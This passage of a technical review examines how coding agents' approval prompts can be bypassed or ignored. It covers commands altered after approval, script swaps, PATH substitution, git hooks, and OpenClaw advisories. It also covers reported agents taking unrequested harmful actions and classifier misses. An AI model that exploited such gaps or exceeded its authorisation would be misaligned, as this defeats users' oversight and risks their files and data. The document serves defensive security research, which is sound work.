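The comparison catches any change to the record:

| Change after approval | Result |
|---|---|
| `hi` becomes `hello` | Refused |
| `["echo","hi"]` becomes `["echo hi"]` | Refused, although the two look alike when joined with spaces |
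| `/tmp` becomes another folder | Refused |
| `FOO` gets a different value | Refused |
| Another program named `echo` replaces the original | Runs, because the record contains only the name |

A tool could get the same protection by comparing the full records, but a hash is short enough to include in an approval message and store in a log. A simpler design doesn't rely on the later request at all. OpenClaw stores the approved plan and sends it to the machine that runs the command. If the requester has changed the command, folder or session since approval, OpenClaw rejects the run.

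Before version 2026.2.26, someone could reuse an OpenClaw approval with different environment variables (GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows*, 2026). The fix added a hash of the environment to the approval. OpenClaw's code also lets an approval prompt list the names of the variables without their values, presumably because values can include passwords, so a person can approve values they never saw.

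*Approval cards v2* describes how Bernstein, a tool that asks a human operator to approve an agent's actions, hashes the whole approval prompt. The prompt includes the action, the agent's stated reason, an estimate of the possible damage, instructions for undoing the action and an expiry time. A decision has to repeat the exact hash, and Bernstein rejects it if the hash doesn't match or the time has passed. The log can later serve as proof of what the operator saw.

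A prompt can be uninformative or false even when the hash matches. As documented, Bernstein's action field contains the tool's name and only a hash of its arguments. Operators can't read a command from its hash, so the agent's written reason may be the part of the card they understand best. The card would then meet Weng's condition on binding better than the one on truthful rendering.

### When the script changes but the command doesn't

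Suppose `greet.sh` contains `echo hi`, and a person approves `bash greet.sh`. Before the command runs, another program replaces the file's contents with `date`. The argv, folder and environment are unchanged, so the hash still matches and the tool runs `date`.

The record has to include the contents of the script as well, or a hash of them:

```json
{
  "argv": ["bash", "greet.sh"],
  "cwd": "/tmp",
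  "env": {},
  "files": {"greet.sh": "<SHA-256 of the contents>"}
}
```

Changing `echo hi` to `date` now changes the file's hash and therefore the record's hash, so the mediator refuses the command. A small gap remains if bash reopens the file after the check, because the file could change in between. Running a protected copy of the version the mediator checked closes this gap.

OpenClaw tries to find the one local file that a command will run and refuses to continue if that file changes after approval. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unrecognized script runners could bypass system.run approval integrity* (2026), it originally did this only for certain script-running programs. Since version 2026.3.11, it has refused to run any approved interpreter command if it can't identify exactly one file. This blocks some ordinary work, including scripts started through a package manager. OpenClaw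 calls the file check "best-effort" because a script can load other files that the approval record doesn't list.

A matching hash proves that a script hasn't changed, but not that anyone read it. A useful approval prompt would also show the script's contents or let the person open the exact copy that will run.

### Effects outside the record

In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested what happens when Claude Code has permission to run a command but something else changes what the command does. In one test, the saved permission covered a single `git commit` command, which records changes to a project. The project also contained a hook, a script that git runs automatically, which added every changed file to the commit.

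The permitted command ran in 9 of 20 runs, and each time the hook added an edit to a notes file that the permission didn't mention. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower command, which Claude Code refused. In the remaining run, the agent didn't try to commit.

Another test placed a different program named `cat` where the shell would find it before the usual one. The substitute ran in all 20 attempts because Claude Code compared the text of the command, not the program it would run. Adding the program's full path and a hash of its contents to the record would detect this substitution, but not the hook, which git finds after it starts.

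Wang also built a stronger form of binding, in which the hash includes a secret key as well as the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. An agent without the key can't create a valid approval. When Wang replayed 118 recorded runs through the check, it stopped every case in which a helper agent used the main agent's permission. But it stopped only one of the nine commits, and only because that command had an extra part at the end. The prototype also kept its key in a file that the agent might have been able to read.

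Wang designed these test environments to fail, so the rates don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary projects. Whether the commit was a display-execution mismatch is also debatable, because a developer who installed the hook would expect it to add the files, while someone new to the project would not. Wang avoids guessing what people expect by stating in advance which effects each permission covers.

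### Weng's prototype

Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, decodes disguised commands, reads the scripts they name and checks for dangerous effects. It records where files came from, so it can treat a script from the internet differently from one the agent wrote under supervision. It then generates a description from its own findings and binds the approval to a hash of the action. Commands it classifies as harmless run without a prompt.

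The prototype does not intercept a real agent's actions and has no trusted path for showing prompts and receiving answers, though Weng assumes that both exist. If an agent could start a program without going through the mediator, neither the description nor the hash would protect the user. The evaluation therefore tests two parts of the design rather than a complete defence.

Weng tested the analysis on 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and passed the rest without warning. It identified a specific danger in 405 commands and labelled another 792, about two-thirds of those it flagged, as uninspectable.

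The 133 commands that it missed varied in seriousness. Eighty-five wrote to temporary folders, 19 wrote to files in the project, and 8 did simple things such as creating a folder. Weng describes the remaining 21 as genuine failures of the analysis, for example where a text editor can start another program. Counting only those 21 would reduce the miss rate to 1.6%, but that would be too generous because a file in a temporary folder can do harm when a later command runs it.

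The 10.0% miss rate is more informative than the prototype's perfect score on 22 malicious examples chosen or written by Weng, because someone else compiled the catalogue. But it isn't fully independent, because Weng added checks to lower it after an earlier version missed 15.0% of the same commands. A new set of commands might produce a higher rate.

The prototype also refused all three commands that Weng swapped after approval. Weng fairly calls this a demonstration that the mechanism works correctly. Three cases are enough to show that the comparison runs, and it should catch other changes to the record because of how SHA-256 is designed.

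### Missed risks and constant prompts

Weng then tested 28,798 examples of normal use from tldr-pages, a community collection of short command guides. The prototype required approval for 95.9% of them and could not classify 87.0%. An agent that ran 200 such commands in a day would interrupt its user about 192 times.

Most of these prompts appeared because the program was not on the prototype's trust list. Commands that use a listed program pass without a prompt unless something else in the command looks dangerous. Adding a program to the list therefore reduces the number of prompts but lets some misuse of that program through. Every silent miss in the GTFOBins test involved a trusted program. An empty list would prevent almost all misses, but the prototype would then prompt for almost every command.

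Across the two tests, the prototype was slightly more likely to ask about a normal command (95.9%) than about a misuse (90.0%), so users could not judge the danger from whether a prompt appeared. This is probably partly because GTFOBins concentrates on common programs, which are more likely to be on the trust list. Specific warnings were more informative, since the prototype named a danger in about 30% of the misuse examples and about 9% of the normal ones. A tool should therefore make "this deletes files permanently" look very different from "this program is unfamiliar".

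The prompt rate would probably be lower in practice. The tldr collection covers 6,503 tools, many of them rare, while a coding agent may mostly use a few dozen. A developer could add those to the list, but they are also the programs that an attacker would try to misuse. Weng concludes that a mediator that only reads commands can trade one of the two errors for the other but can't avoid both.

### Do people read accurate prompts?

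All four conditions concern the tool. Weng does not settle whether a person understands a correct prompt, and a tool that displays every command accurately and runs exactly what was approved still gives little protection if people approve without reading.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information, for example by showing only `python3 setup.py`. A few cases involved both. People tend to report incidents when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often review succeeds.

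Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

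The survey measures self-reported behavior and can't establish causes. People who use agents more might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for experience and frequency of use. Diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, might help. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives them something specific to check.

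Developers reviewing a permission request have to do more than read the command. They also have to judge the operation's consequences and whether it fits the task they delegated, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested that judgement with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, such as managing email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described every action accurately in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

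Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Most approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have considered helpful, so the figure doesn't show how often people failed to read a prompt. Without that action, the rate was about 32%. Twelve of 34 people let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

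Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each category of action. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved about two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

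So reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. However, Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully random one. The sessions were also too short to show much about approval fatigue, the loss of attention from repeatedly answering the same kind of prompt.

### Anthropic's figures on manual and automatic review

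Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence of approval fatigue from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. At some point, each tester saw a permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of fatigue than the drop in blocking, because even an attentive person would approve nearly all prompts if nearly all the commands were safe.

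Auto mode sends most consequential actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether each may run. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers' results are strong evidence that many people miss an obvious danger in an otherwise routine series of prompts, but weaker evidence about developers working on their own systems. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them.

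Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. An action counted as seriously harmful if a model rated its harm at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic's example of that level is deleting rows from a company's live database.

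These percentages do not apply to all sessions. Anthropic looked only at sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. If the system flagged auto mode sessions more often, the overall comparison could be different. Suppose that it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and that it missed no serious harm. The rates among all sessions would then be:

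```text
Manual:    1% × 6.3% = 0.063%
Auto mode: 3% × 2.4% = 0.072%
```

The order would reverse if auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

Anthropic also did not assign users to the two modes at random. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is, or they may use auto mode for longer and harder tasks, which would make auto mode look worse. A better comparison would assign similar users at random and count harm in every session. It would still compare auto mode only with Claude Code's current prompts, not with prompts that explain a command's effects.

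An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favourable result for the classifier. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The testers' low average doesn't contradict this, because the most careful people may differ greatly from the average.

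### Limiting the damage with a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can do even if the person approving it misreads the prompt. It might let the command write only to the project folder and block all network connections. If a person approves `bash greet.sh` and the script tries to change a file elsewhere, the operating system blocks the change. The script may still do something the person didn't expect, but it can do less damage.

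The same limits apply to any program the command starts, including ones that a binding record doesn't list. In Wang's test with the altered `cat`, a sandbox could have kept the program away from files outside the project. It would not have prevented the unwanted commit, because the hook used only files that the agent needed permission to change. Weng's design also needs a sandbox, to stop the agent from bypassing the mediator.

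A sandbox can also help a reviewer predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a cleanup command that deletes only temporary build files in one project but source code in another. The command's text is identical in both projects, so neither a person nor a classifier could distinguish the two cases by reading it. The paper's system, Caper, saves a copy of the sandbox's state, runs the command there and records what happens. A separate model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved state.

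In a test where ordinary-looking tools hid harmful behaviour, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the six other systems tested, including Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. These results support showing effects as well as commands. However, the researchers built the test themselves, and the version of auto mode they tested used an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's. The reviewer was also a model, so the study doesn't show whether people would make better decisions with the same report.

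Caper turns off the network because restoring a saved state can't recall a message that has already left the computer. But many development tasks need a connection, for example to download a library. A sandbox can permit certain websites, but a request to one of them can also carry private data out. Anthropic says that sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of maintenance because users have to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. People who find this too restrictive may turn the sandbox off.

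As a compromise, a tool can run commands inside the sandbox without a prompt and ask only when a command needs to leave it. The prompt should show the exact command and the access it needs, and the approval should cover nothing else. This would probably reduce fatigue, although Yan's results are a reason to test whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

The project folder still needs protection because the agent must be able to change it. Backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, can undo much of the damage, but they don't help if someone runs an altered file before noticing the change. For example, if a sandboxed command rewrites `greet.sh` and the developer later runs that script in an ordinary terminal, it runs with all of the developer's permissions.
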